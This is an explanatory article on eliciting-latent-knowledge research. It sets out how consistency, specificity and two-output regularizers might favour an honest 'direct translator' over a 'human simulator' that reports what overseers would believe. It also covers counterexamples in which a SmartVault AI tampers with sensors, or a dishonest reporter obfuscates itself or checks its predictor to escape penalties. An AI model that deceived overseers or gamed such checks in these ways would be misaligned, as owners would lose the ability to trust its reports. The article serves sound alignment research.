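# Consistency and indistinguishability regularizers for honest reporters

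## Predictor, reporter and the two ways to answer

Consistency and indistinguishability regularizers are penalty terms that researchers add when they train an AI model to honestly answer questions about what another AI system has worked out. Training on human-labelled answers alone cannot guarantee honesty, because a model that works out what a human would believe and reports that gives the same answers as an honest model on every question humans can label. A consistency regularizer penalizes inconsistent answers, for instance answers that conflict across different situations or with those of a separately trained model. An indistinguishability regularizer penalizes the model when the human's beliefs can be predicted from its internal workings or from the data it receives.

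Consistency and indistinguishability regularizers both belong to research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about things its overseers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) laid out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. Most later work uses their example and vocabulary.

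### The SmartVault

The example is the SmartVault, a high-security building that protects a diamond. No human knows how to operate all of its many sensors and actuators well, so an AI system does it. The system is built around a **predictor**, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next if the vault carries out those actions. The system runs the predictor on many candidate sequences, scores each predicted video with a model of human judgement, and executes the sequence whose video scores highest.

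Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still watch the predicted video. One sequence might defeat the robber. Another might swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it shows an intact diamond whatever happens in the room. Both videos look fine, so nothing in the search favors the first sequence. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues are unwilling to rely on them because a more capable system may find plans that defeat every sensor, and because a design that requires owners to keep adding sensors to guard against their own vault is dangerous in itself.

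The predictor, however, must have the missing information in some form, because it correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the tampering and could hardly do so unless its computation took the tampering into account. The predictor's internal activations, which encode its information about the world, are its **latent state**. A **reporter** is a model that reads the latent state and answers questions in human language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In the original design, the reporter is a second output attached to the predictor, so the two share the computation that determines what is going on. With an honest reporter, the owners could discard any plan for which the answer is "no" without needing to understand how the theft worked.

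The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, its plans are simple, and its attempts at tampering are easy to spot. Humans watch, answer the questions they are sure about, and train the reporter to give the same answers. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that no human can follow.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

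To see what such training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows between them. A node might stand for something large ("the diamond is in the room") or something tiny ("the voltage on this wire"). Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each possible value, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together the rules assign a probability to every complete state of the world that the net can describe. Inference means fixing the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the values of all the others. This can be very hard, because it amounts to finding the best explanations for an observation.

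The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, then infers the rest, including its forecast of the second part of the video. The human labeller has a different net, the **human's model**, whose nodes are familiar objects and events. The labeller watches the whole video, looks at the actions, infers the values of the other nodes, and answers the question using the relevant nodes.

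An honest reporter, the **direct translator**, works like this:

1. It takes the probabilities that the predictor has already computed for its own nodes.
2. For each node in the human's model, it applies a function that converts some of the predictor's nodes into a value for that node.
3. It answers the question from the human's nodes, as the human would.

Suppose the predictor has one node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the human's values covers its position, and sets the human's node to that value.

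The **human simulator** replaces the first two steps and keeps the last. It takes from the predictor only the video, including the predicted part, and the actions. It runs the human's inference on them and sets each node in the human's model to what the human would conclude from watching, whereas the direct translator sets it to what the human ought to believe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under varying levels of oversight, also uses the names "direct translator" and "human simulator".

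For the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the answers come out as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Label the human can give with confidence | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a fake screen, which later rips | Diamond in place, then a torn screen | No | No | No |
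| A robber takes it and the tampering leaves no trace | Diamond in place | None | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when tampering is undetectable, and no trustworthy labels exist for those cases. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator must give the same answer in both because it uses only the footage. If training produces a human simulator, the vault again chooses plans that fool the owner.

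Better labels move this boundary but don't remove it. A human operator could devise tricks that would fool other humans, then label the results correctly because the operator knows what happened. A reporter could match those labels by doing more thorough inference in the human's model than any one observer does. If people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera, it would check for all hundred. AI assistants could enlarge the human's model by teaching the humans more, but the reporter could then simulate the better-informed humans. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that gradient descent, the procedure that trains the predictor, can acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than any process that keeps humans informed along the way. The human's model therefore means everything the labellers understand with all the help available to them, and the worry is about what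 the predictor has learned beyond that.

### What a regularizer does

A regularizer is a penalty that the designers add to the training loss in order to favour one model over another that fits the data equally well. For a reporter, the sum is

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

where the answer loss measures how badly the reporter's answers match the human labels, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty (0.1 in the pseudocode of Christiano and colleagues). One of their simplest penalties is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, a rough measure of how complicated the reporter is.

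Suppose the labels contain no errors. Both reporters then match them perfectly and have the same answer loss. Subtracting one total from the other leaves

loss of translator − loss of simulator = λ × (penalty of translator − penalty of simulator).

The sign of the right-hand side does not depend on λ, so the reporter with the smaller penalty has the smaller total loss, however weak the penalty is. Assuming training finds the reporter with the smallest loss, the penalty alone determines which one the designers get.

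A human simulator reproduces the labellers' mistakes and a direct translator does not, so each labelling mistake gives the simulator an advantage in answer loss. If these advantages add up to e, the translator has the lower total loss only when λ times the gap between the simulator's penalty and its own exceeds e. Christiano and colleagues set errors aside because a regularizer that clearly favours the translator on perfect data will still favour it when some labels are wrong, and nobody can tell how much error it can withstand until someone has such a regularizer. They also list ways to keep errors rare, such as applying a loss only when a human is confident that another answer is better, and training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong.

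A recent proof supports looking beyond the labels. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent the environment as a diagram of causes and effects, some of which the developers cannot observe. In their running example, an AI system reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. They prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such training might still produce an honest system by luck, and the result does not rule out a penalty that depends on how the reporter computes its answers.

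The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had come to a similar view from its own failed attempts. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its call for outside ideas, ARC suspected that a solution needs a loss term that depends on the model's structure. It thought the likeliest exception was some way of making the loss computationally hard to game, perhaps with consistency checks, which test whether many answers fit together.

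### Why honesty may cost more

Which reporter has the smaller penalty depends on how much work each has to do. The human simulator needs a description of the human's model, a way to do inference in it, and a way to extract the video from the latent state. The size of that job depends on the human's model. The direct translator needs a function from the predictor's nodes to each human concept, and those functions can become longer and slower as the predictor becomes larger and stranger. Most counterexamples to proposed regularizers rest on this pessimistic assumption: **the cost of simulating the human stays fixed while the cost of translating grows with the predictor, without any limit.**

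Christiano and colleagues illustrate the assumption with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor has learned these rules. Its latent state is a probability distribution over possible histories of the grid, and it discards every history that conflicts with the observations.

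The humans in this world see only the total cell counts in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they think in terms of objects: a thing of size 5 that drifts diagonally, a still thing of size 4, and an "active" region that forms when two objects collide and settles into the still thing on 5% of steps. When asked how probable it is that a drifting object is at a certain place at a certain time, the direct translator converts "drifting object" into its exact pattern of cells and adds up the probability of all the histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The human simulator works out the cell counts each history would produce, infers from them which objects a human would suppose were present, and adds up the probability of the histories in which a human would suppose a drifting object was there at that time.

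As the objects are made of more cells, the translator's length and running time grow in proportion to the size of the patterns, because it has to store every cell of each pattern and match every cell when it looks for one. The human's theory, with its sizes, speeds and rates of decay, grows more slowly. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people in a world of larger objects would make correspondingly coarser observations, which limits the computation their inference needs. For large enough objects, translation is therefore the more complicated and the slower of the two programs. The predictor can still have a short description, however long it takes to run, because the rules never change.

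A penalty on complexity fails when the predictor is large enough, because the direct translator is then more complex than the human simulator and is penalized more. A penalty on computation time fails in the same way if the training questions require only easy inference in the human's model, because the human simulator can do that inference with a fixed amount of computation.

It is still unclear how realistic the assumption is. Christiano and colleagues concede that translation from fundamental physics could not keep getting harder forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. Their better evidence is that the internals of existing neural networks already look complicated, so translating them into human concepts might be complicated too. They also leave open whether well-chosen training questions could make the human simulator do such difficult inference that answering honestly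 would take less computation.

### Builder and breaker

ARC tests proposals on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor and the human reason. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may reply that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training would select the good reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

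The SmartVault example already contains one full round. The builder proposes training the reporter on easy questions, and the breaker supposes that the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. The builder hopes training will produce the direct translator, and the breaker offers the human simulator as a counterexample. In later rounds, the breaker can propose subtler reporters, including human simulators whose workings someone has deliberately obfuscated to escape a particular penalty.

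A wrong answer counts as a win for the breaker only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. For example, the model might correctly predict the footage that follows a theft but answer that no theft took place. Borderline cases do not count, such as whether a diamond is still the same diamond after someone has replaced its atoms one at a time over many years.

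A **counterexample** is a plausible world in which the training method would select a dishonest reporter. It shows that failure is possible, but not how likely it is. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* explains that under worst-case reasoning, the breaker may use any such world, no matter how improbable. Christiano and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that a method that works on today's systems may stop working soon after systems outgrow their overseers, leaving little time to find another. One objection is that the game can rule out methods that would have worked on any system people actually build. ARC's researchers did not take their own counterexamples as proof that the problem is hopeless. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

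In early 2022 ARC opened the game to outsiders and offered prizes for any strategy that survived every counterexample on its list. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. In its published results, ARC sorted the main families of proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. Several of those families were consistency or indistinguishability regularizers.

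## Penalizing reporters that fit many different predictors

Penalties on a reporter's size or running time can fail when the predictor is very large, because an honest reporter may then be larger and slower than a dishonest one. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed a **specificity penalty**, which penalizes a reporter more if it would also work with many other predictors.

### A dictionary for one predictor

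The direct translator is like a dictionary. To tell whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. This works only if those nodes represent what the translator assumes. If the predictor used the 187th node for the room's temperature instead, the check would produce gibberish. The translator makes assumptions like this for every human concept, so many possible changes to the predictor would spoil its answers.

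The human simulator uses only the predictor's nodes that represent the video and the actions. It would keep giving sensible answers if someone replaced everything else in the predictor, as long as the new predictor represented videos in the same way. It therefore works with far more predictors than the translator does.

Christiano and colleagues suggest adding a term like this to the penalty on complexity or computation time:

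log(number of predictors the reporter works with)

A reporter "works with" a predictor if, roughly speaking, its answers look plausible to a human who sees the predicted video.

Description length gives a reason to use the logarithm. Suppose there are 2^10,000 candidate predictors, so picking one takes 10,000 bits. If only 2^4,500 of them work with a certain reporter, then picking the right one given that reporter takes only 4,500 bits, which is the logarithm of the number of compatible predictors. Adding the size of the reporter gives the length of a description of the reporter and predictor together.

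The translator's many parameters specify how the predictor implements each human concept, so for anyone who knows the human's model, they also contain a lot of information about the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this "double duty" because the parameters define the reporter and also help define the predictor. If this works very well, the predictor and the translator together might need hardly any more parameters than the predictor alone. They might also need fewer than the predictor and the human simulator together, because the simulator's parameters mostly describe a human and contain little information about the predictor.

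### Estimating the number

Nobody can count the predictors that work with a given reporter. The algorithm in the appendix of Christiano and colleagues' report instead measures how hard it is to find one:

1. A search starts from the real predictor's parameters and looks for an alternative predictor with the lowest possible cost L, where L is the alternative's inconsistency with the reporter plus its size (again, the sum of the squares of its parameters).
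2. To measure inconsistency, the alternative predicts a video for a situation from the dataset. A human asks a question about the predicted video, the reporter answers it by reading the alternative's latent state, and the human scores the answer.
3. The penalty on the reporter is L(predictor) − L(alternative) + size of the reporter.

The test compares the reporter's answers only with the alternative predictor's own videos, so the alternative can pass even if it predicts an imaginary world, as long as the answers fit that world.

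The difference L(predictor) − L(alternative) is a proxy for the logarithm of the number of predictors consistent with the reporter. If the simplest consistent predictor takes 5,500 bits to describe and the real one takes 10,000, then consistency leaves 4,500 bits free. There are 2^4,500 ways to fill them in, which is roughly the number of 10,000-bit predictors consistent with the reporter. Christiano and colleagues describe the difference as penalizing the predictor for any complexity beyond what consistency with the reporter requires.

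As written, the algorithm runs a new search at every training step. In practice, the designers would keep one alternative predictor and update it while they train the real one, which takes much less computation. This also prevents training from favouring reporters that make the search intractable, which could happen if each search were a separate problem. A reporter's penalty falls when the search returns an alternative that does badly on the search's objective, even if the search simply failed to find a better one. Christiano and colleagues think a real algorithm would need to examine training in detail and measure how much the reporter compresses each step of gradient descent, instead of trying to compress the finished predictor.

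### An example with costs

The penalty can reverse the result of a plain complexity penalty, as in this example with invented figures. The real predictor has a complexity of 10,000 units.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the reporter | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of the cheapest alternative predictor | 5,500 | 500 |
| L(predictor) − L(alternative) | 4,500 | 9,500 |
| Total penalty | 10,500 | 11,500 |

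The simulator is 4,000 units smaller than the translator, but the specificity penalty makes the translator's total 1,000 units lower. Any predictor that works with the translator must contain much of the right structure, so even the simplest alternative is complex. The simulator needs only a very simple predictor that produces ordinary-looking videos.

The real predictor adds the same amount to both columns, so the comparison depends on each reporter's size minus the size of its smallest alternative predictor. This difference is 500 for the translator and 1,500 for the simulator. Of the translator's 6,000 units, 5,500 are offset because they describe the predictor.

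The result depends on a demanding test of consistency. If the human only judges whether individual answers fit individual videos, the simplest consistent predictor is one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens. Its videos might show a quiet room with a diamond on a pedestal, and even the translator could answer questions about that room correctly. The translator's simplest alternative might then need 500 units too, which would raise the translator's penalty to 15,500. Christiano and colleagues would rule out such predictors by also checking conditional probabilities, because these predictors assign far too low a probability to almost every event.

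Now suppose the real predictor has a size of only 1,000 units, while the reporters are the same size as before. The search starts from the real predictor, which already works with the translator, so the smallest alternative cannot be larger than 1,000. The real predictor's size minus the alternative's is therefore at least zero, and the translator's penalty is at least its own size of 6,000. The simulator's penalty is 1,000 − 500 + 2,000 = 2,500. The translator gets the larger penalty because it has 6,000 units of parameters to describe a predictor of only 1,000 units.

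### The simulator that checks its predictor

A dishonest reporter can also make itself specific by memorizing what the predictor is supposed to look like and comparing that with the predictor it is reading. If the two match, it answers as a human simulator would, and otherwise it answers with nonsense. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score for specificity.

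The check takes very little computation. The reporter can make one random spot check before each question, and it will then give nonsense answers to at least some questions when paired with a slightly different predictor. A few spot checks can make the reporter more sensitive to the details of the predictor than the direct translator is. A penalty on computation time therefore does not help much, and training can favor the direct translator only if memorizing the predictor takes too many parameters.

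In the example with the 10,000-unit predictor, the translator has a lower penalty than a simulator that stores the whole predictor. This simulator has a size of 12,000, and the real predictor is the only one consistent with it, so its penalty is 10,000 − 10,000 + 12,000 = 12,000, compared with 10,500 for the translator. Storing part of the predictor is no better, because each stored unit adds one unit to the reporter's size and raises the size of the smallest consistent predictor by about one unit at most.

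With the 1,000-unit predictor, the checking simulator has a size of 3,000 and a penalty of 3,000, slightly worse than the ordinary simulator's penalty of 2,500. The designers might try to favor the translator by giving more weight to the difference between the predictor and its alternative. This would raise the ordinary simulator's penalty without limit, but the checking simulator's penalty would stay at 3,000 because its difference is zero. The checking simulator would therefore still have a lower penalty than the translator, which cannot get below 6,000.

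Like the Game of Life predictor, a low-level model of physics can have a short description and still have an enormous number of nodes and arrows, because the same simple laws govern every atom. The checking simulator has to store only the laws, because it can pick an atom at random and check whether it moves according to them. The translator may still be long and slow. The predictor is therefore large enough that the penalties on size and computation time fail, and simple enough that the specificity penalty fails too.

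This counterexample needs a simple predictor, and perhaps no predictor of the real world is simple enough. A good predictor has to model both how atoms behave and how they are likely to be arranged at the start. For example, it must assign a high probability to arrangements that represent humans, and the part that does this contains all its information about human psychology, so it cannot be short.

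Christiano and colleagues doubt that this fixes the penalty. Both reporters fully specify how a human answers questions, so they are equally useful for compressing the part of the predictor that describes humans. The simulator is smaller, so the translator would have to make up the difference by compressing the rest of the predictor. They also note that a predictor might start from much simpler conditions from which humans later evolve. They don't consider the question completely settled, and they still see significant promise in the specificity penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is the typical case.

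Two proposals submitted to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest would also penalize reporters that someone could easily adapt to work with many predictors. A deliberately obfuscated simulator can still evade this penalty.

### Letting consistency fill in the reporter

The specificity penalty uses the reporter to shorten the description of the predictor. When the predictor's description is already short, the translator has the long description, and Christiano and colleagues suggest using consistency to shorten that too. Their method would train only part of the reporter directly, then fill in the rest in whatever way makes the answers consistent. The directly trained part would be selected according to how well the completed reporter answers questions.

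Their example, which they call unrealistic, is a predictor that represents the world in terms of quarks. A full translator would have to specify which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. A shortened one would specify only that a diamond is some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly, and occurs in the Earth's mantle. A search over possible definitions would then pick one that fits these facts.

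This could be shorter than the human simulator, which has to include everything a human knows about diamonds. A few facts may be enough to pick out diamonds uniquely, and the other facts then become predictions. If they come true, that is evidence the search found the right definition. The designers could write the facts into the reporter, or leave gaps in it and fill them in so that the result looks consistent to a human overseer.

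In the example with the 1,000-unit predictor, shortening the translator from 6,000 units to under 1,500 would bring their combined length below 2,500 units. The ordinary simulator is 2,500 units long by itself, so the translator would beat it however short the simulator's alternative predictor was. Christiano and colleagues think combining the two techniques could plausibly make the predictor and translator together simpler than the predictor and simulator.

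The main difficulty is that the search needs a simple way to exclude human simulators. The definition "whatever a human watching the video would conclude is a diamond" also fits the facts about diamonds, so if the family of definitions includes it, the search will produce the human simulator. The designers could use training to choose the family instead of writing it by hand. But nobody knows whether a suitable family exists, so this does little to reassure Christiano and colleagues.

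### The two-output proposal

Both techniques grew out of Christiano's earlier 2021 proposal, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. It considers a model that watches video of the recent past and answers questions about the future, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. If the model can predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, a translator would reveal this when asked, but a human simulator might conceal it.

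The human simulator takes very little to specify in this setting. The predictor already needs a detailed model of people to predict what they will do, so the simulator can just look up a labeller's predicted answer. The translator has to specify how natural language relates to the world, even though the predictor already models people who know this. To avoid specifying language twice, Christiano proposed specifying it in the translator and then inferring much of the predictor's model of people from it.

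The model in his proposal has two outputs, a translator and a human simulator, which share nearly all of their computation. Learning fills in the parameters in two stages:

1. The first stage sets both outputs and part of the predictor, but none of the facts about how people answer questions.
2. The second stage sets the rest of the predictor, including the facts about people, on the condition that the two outputs agree on the training questions.

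We can picture the second stage as repeatedly drawing the remaining parameters at random until the outputs agree. If a fraction p of the draws produces agreement, discarding the others makes each remaining draw 1/p times as probable, which shortens its description by log2(1/p) bits.

Christiano illustrates the saving with a predictor that takes N bits, where N is a trillion, a translator that takes 10,000 bits and a simulator that takes 1,000. The honest model takes N + 10,000 bits and the dishonest one takes N + 1,000, so under a plain preference for simplicity, training favours the dishonest one.

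In the two-stage version, the first stage takes N/2 + 11,000 bits to specify half the predictor and both outputs. The second stage would take another N/2 bits if the outputs didn't have to agree. But they agree only if the people in the predictor use language correctly, and almost no randomly drawn people would. Christiano assumes that random people are as unlikely to use language correctly as a random translator is, a probability of 2^−10,000. Requiring agreement therefore reduces the second stage by 10,000 bits. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the dishonest model.

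The assumption about random people could be wrong. If the predictor simulated physics from the big bang and waited for language users to evolve and take over, a random draw would probably be much better at producing correct language than a random translator would be, and agreement would save fewer bits. Christiano thinks such cases are manageable if people also get AI help with labelling.

At best, the method removes the simulator's advantage. The two outputs also agree whenever one copies the other, so agreement cannot save more bits than the translator took to specify. Something else has to favour the translator, so Christiano proposes labelling the data in two ways. In the simple process, a person in the situation answers the questions. In the complex process, people use AI help to examine camera footage, computer records and answers from many observers, and try to work out the right answer.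 The small dataset contains only questions that the simple process answers correctly. The large one adds some questions where the simple process makes a mistake and the complex process catches it. The two outputs have to agree on the small dataset, but the first output also has to match the large one.

Christiano supposes that simulating the simple process takes 1,000 bits and simulating the complex process takes 2,000. There are nine possible pairs of outputs, and these are the most important:

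| First output | Second output | Cost of the outputs (bits) | Saved by agreement (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Simulates simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Translator | Simulates complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Simulates complex process | Same as first | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Simulates complex process | Simulates simple process | At least 2,000 | Must be less than 1,000 | More than N + 1,000 |
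| Simulates simple process | Any | – | – | Does not fit the large dataset |

The translator wins if all the assumptions hold, but Christiano calls them "somewhat-heroic". The fourth row, for example, assumes that the two labelling processes would often agree even if the predictor's picture of people were random. Christiano expected few of the specific details to survive.

### Conditions that a dishonest model can use

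Hubinger, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), examined the proposal after working on it with Christiano. He asked whether a preference for simplicity might be enough on its own, since the predictor already models people who speak a language and the translator could reuse what they know. He thought this very plausible but found cases where it fails. If the predictor models people as collections of neurons, the translator has no easy way to read off what their words mean. If it models their reasoning, mistakes included, a translator that copies the reasoning also copies the mistakes.

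He then restated the proposal in a way that makes its main weakness clear. The second output can be a yes-or-no check, and learning keeps only the second-stage parameters for which the check returns "yes" on all the training data. In the honest model, the check tests whether the translator and simulator agree. But the check can impose any condition, and the model needs only enough bits to specify that condition, so a dishonest model can save bits in the same way.

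The dishonest model could leave the whole predictor to the second stage and require it to be logically consistent. Most random predictors are not, so this short condition saves many bits. The honest model can respond by requiring both logical consistency and agreement between the outputs. However, if logical consistency already determines much of how the people in the predictor use language, agreement saves fewer bits, and the savings no longer offset the bits needed to specify the translator. Hubinger calls this the composition problem.

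The specificity penalty has the same weakness. The human simulator in the 10,000-unit example could answer with nonsense whenever it finds a contradiction in the predictor's state. If this check adds 100 units to the simulator's complexity and raises the complexity of the simplest alternative predictor from 500 to 5,000, the simulator's penalty falls from 11,500 to 10,000 − 5,000 + 2,100 = 7,100. The translator could add the same check. If the reductions in penalty simply added up, the translator's simplest alternative would have complexity 10,000 and its penalty would be 6,100, still lower than the simulator's. If the reductions overlapped and the alternative had complexity only 8,000, the translator's penalty would be 8,100, higher than the simulator's. A dishonest reporter may therefore not need a predictor that is simple to describe if it can find a short test that most other predictors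 fail.

Hubinger's most damaging objection to the original proposal is that a dishonest model can exploit the training data. If one part of each input can be predicted from another, the model can require the second-stage predictor to make those predictions correctly. This condition is so strong that it may determine most of the predictor, including its model of how people use language. Requiring the outputs to agree would then add almost no further constraint.

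Hubinger also describes a bit-splitting problem with how the parameters are divided between the two stages. If the penalty on a parameter is the square of how far it moves from its starting value, moving it a distance d in one stage gives a penalty of d², while moving it d/2 in each stage gives d²/2. The penalty therefore favours spreading every part of the model across both stages, but the argument works only if the facts about people are in the second stage. A penalty proportional to the distance would be the same either way. He suggests looking for neural networks in which both groups of parameters can grow, with a penalty proportional to their size.

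### Agreement on every possible input

To stop a dishonest model from exploiting the training data, Hubinger considered requiring the condition to hold on all possible inputs. People are wrong about some things, so the honest model can't require its two outputs to agree everywhere. It would require agreement only on questions that the people in the predictor should be able to understand.

A dishonest model can still use the training data indirectly. Suppose some training documents carry a cryptographic signature. The model can apply its condition only to documents with a valid signature, which brings the real data back into the check. A procedure that searches for inputs that violate the condition could avoid this if it never saw the data, because it could not forge signatures. But training such a procedure without showing it the data may be very hard.

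The new version also creates an incentive to learn the wrong people. Training might select people who never do certain things, so that the predictor does not need to represent what would happen if they did. Hubinger's example is a person who lives for a million years. This never happens in the data, and predicting how such a person would behave may be very complicated. People who never choose to live that long are simpler to model, and the two outputs then agree more easily. Like the predictor in which nothing interesting ever happens, this achieves consistency by making the world simpler.

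Christiano suggested holding the translator fixed while training adjusts the rest of the model to make the outputs agree. This removes the incentive to make all questions easy, but he was uneasy that it also made the method harder to analyse. Hubinger found a version he could analyse, which doubled the penalty for avoiding an event in this way. He thought some cases might be severe enough to need more than a doubling. His version also requires drawing models uniformly at random, which is probably impossible with neural networks.

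The most serious problem with checking every input is what Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". If the people in the predictor understand nothing, there are no questions on which the outputs have to agree, so the condition always holds. Such people would not fit the training data, but that does not matter, because the honest model's reduction in bits depends on how hard the condition is to satisfy, and people with no understanding satisfy it very easily. With Christiano's figures, the honest model would again need about N + 11,000 bits, compared with N + 1,000 for the dishonest one.

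Hubinger considers this problem essentially fatal to the version that checks every input, just as the use of training data is essentially fatal to the original. He suggests requiring agreement on "basic" facts about the world, if someone can define them simply without referring to what people understand, and he doesn't think such a definition would be very hard to find. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, Christiano wrote that there were still many problems "very likely to sink this entire family of approaches", and that the first task was to understand them.

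## Penalizing answers that do not fit together across inputs

The specificity penalty tests one reporter against many predictors. Christiano and colleagues also propose running the one real predictor on many inputs and checking whether the reporter's answers fit together. A human simulator picks each answer to satisfy a human who has seen one video, so nothing ensures that its answers about different videos agree.

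### Two nearly identical robberies

Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that shows the diamond in place, and the screen later rips. In a second robbery, the actions are almost the same, but the screen stays intact. Asked whether the camera was tampered with, the direct translator answers "yes" both times, while the human simulator answers "yes" for the torn screen and "no" for the intact one.

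Each of the simulator's answers looks reasonable by itself, and a human can see the problem only by comparing them. The robber put up the screen long before it ripped, so the rip cannot have caused the tampering, yet the reporter's account of the tampering depends on the rip. One pair is weak evidence, since the second robber might really have left the camera alone. But if the reporter describes tampering in hundreds of pairs exactly when a human could have spotted it, it is most likely simulating a human.

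Sam Marks submitted a related idea to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest. The center illustrates it with a series of robberies in which the screen goes up in 1 second, then 0.5 seconds, then 0.25, and so on. In the tenth attempt, it goes up entirely between two camera frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth, although the last two robberies are almost identical.

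Christiano tried to use this intuition before the ELK report, in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a follow-up to his two-output proposal. His example compares a real cat in the room with a hacked camera that shows a video of a cat. In some cases close to the hacked one, the hack is imperfect and a viewer can see that something is odd. The simulator describes the perfect hack as a real cat and the imperfect one as a hack, even though the two situations are very similar.

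Christiano wanted to rule this out with a condition on changes that people can describe in words, such as "suppose the camera rotated a little to the left". Translating the predictor's state and then making the change should give the same result as making the change and then translating:

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

Here s′ is a state of the world in the predictor's model, c is the translation, and t is the change, which f′ makes in the predictor's model and f makes in the human's model. He could not get this to work because f′ is very hard to learn. The easy way to get f′ is to carry changes over from the human's model using the simulator's own mapping, which would build the simulator's mistakes into the test.

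### Counting answers over many inputs

The algorithm in the appendix of Christiano and colleagues' report needs no such function. It only counts answers:

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe in words, such as the diamond's location, and list all its possible values.
2. Draw a situation from a dataset. It consists of the first part of a video and a sequence of actions.
3. Run the predictor to get a latent state for what will happen next.
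4. Ask the reporter which of the listed values best describes the quantity.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and divide the count for each value by the total to get a probability distribution.
6. Show a human the quantity, the values and the distribution. The human returns a penalty for how implausible it is that a predictor with an honest reporter would produce that distribution.

When the reporter learns from labelled answers, it reads a latent state based on the whole video. But in step 3 the predictor sees only the beginning and the actions, so nobody has to record what happened next or label the answers. The check can therefore include situations that no human could label, which is where the direct translator and the human simulator disagree. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest added consistency constraints to other regularizers to stop a reporter from making up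 a separate answer to each question that the human is unsure about.

In step 6 the human has to do more than compare the distribution with their own beliefs, because the predictor's model of the world may be more accurate. When a pattern looks odd, the human weighs whether the world has this pattern for reasons they do not understand or the reporter's answers come from a different model than the one that makes the predictions.

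To choose which quantities to check, Christiano and colleagues would search for the checks most likely to expose a bad reporter. Picking quantities at random would work in principle but would waste most of the effort. They would also mostly check conditional probabilities, such as the chance of tampering given a certain kind of action.

If the designers choose the inputs at random, a dishonest reporter does not know which other inputs its answer has to fit, and there are exponentially many possible inputs. Christiano and colleagues compare its position to that of two provers in a result from complexity theory. The provers cannot communicate with each other, and they try to convince a verifier that has much less computing power. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it cannot convince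 the verifier of any claim that would take more memory than that to verify. Two provers find it harder to lie because neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. They need a story that holds up under every combination of questions, and in general they cannot find one even in exponential time.

The hope is that answering honestly would then take less computation than any other way of passing the check. The check looks only at answers, so by the proof of Friedl and colleagues it cannot guarantee honesty, and the reporter might pass by simulating it. A penalty on computation time could still favour the translator if that simulation were slow. Christiano and colleagues would see some value even in a weaker result, where the best reporter sometimes lies but needs to know how to translate in order to answer quickly.

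### The strange correlations

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" works through one suspicious pattern in detail. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Over a certain range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. Chances this high would be unrealistic for random actions, but the argument would be the same with smaller ones.

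Let X be a property of the vault's actions that looks innocent but helps with tampering. For example, the vault might repeatedly access one memory location, which can corrupt nearby locations and be a first step towards corrupting the camera. The human can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but only the predictor knows that it matters.

| When X is present | Predictor's probability | Human's probability |
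|---|---|---|
| The vault tampers with the sensors | 49% | 1% |
| The vault stops the robber | 1% | 1% |
| The diamond looks safe | About 50% | About 2% |

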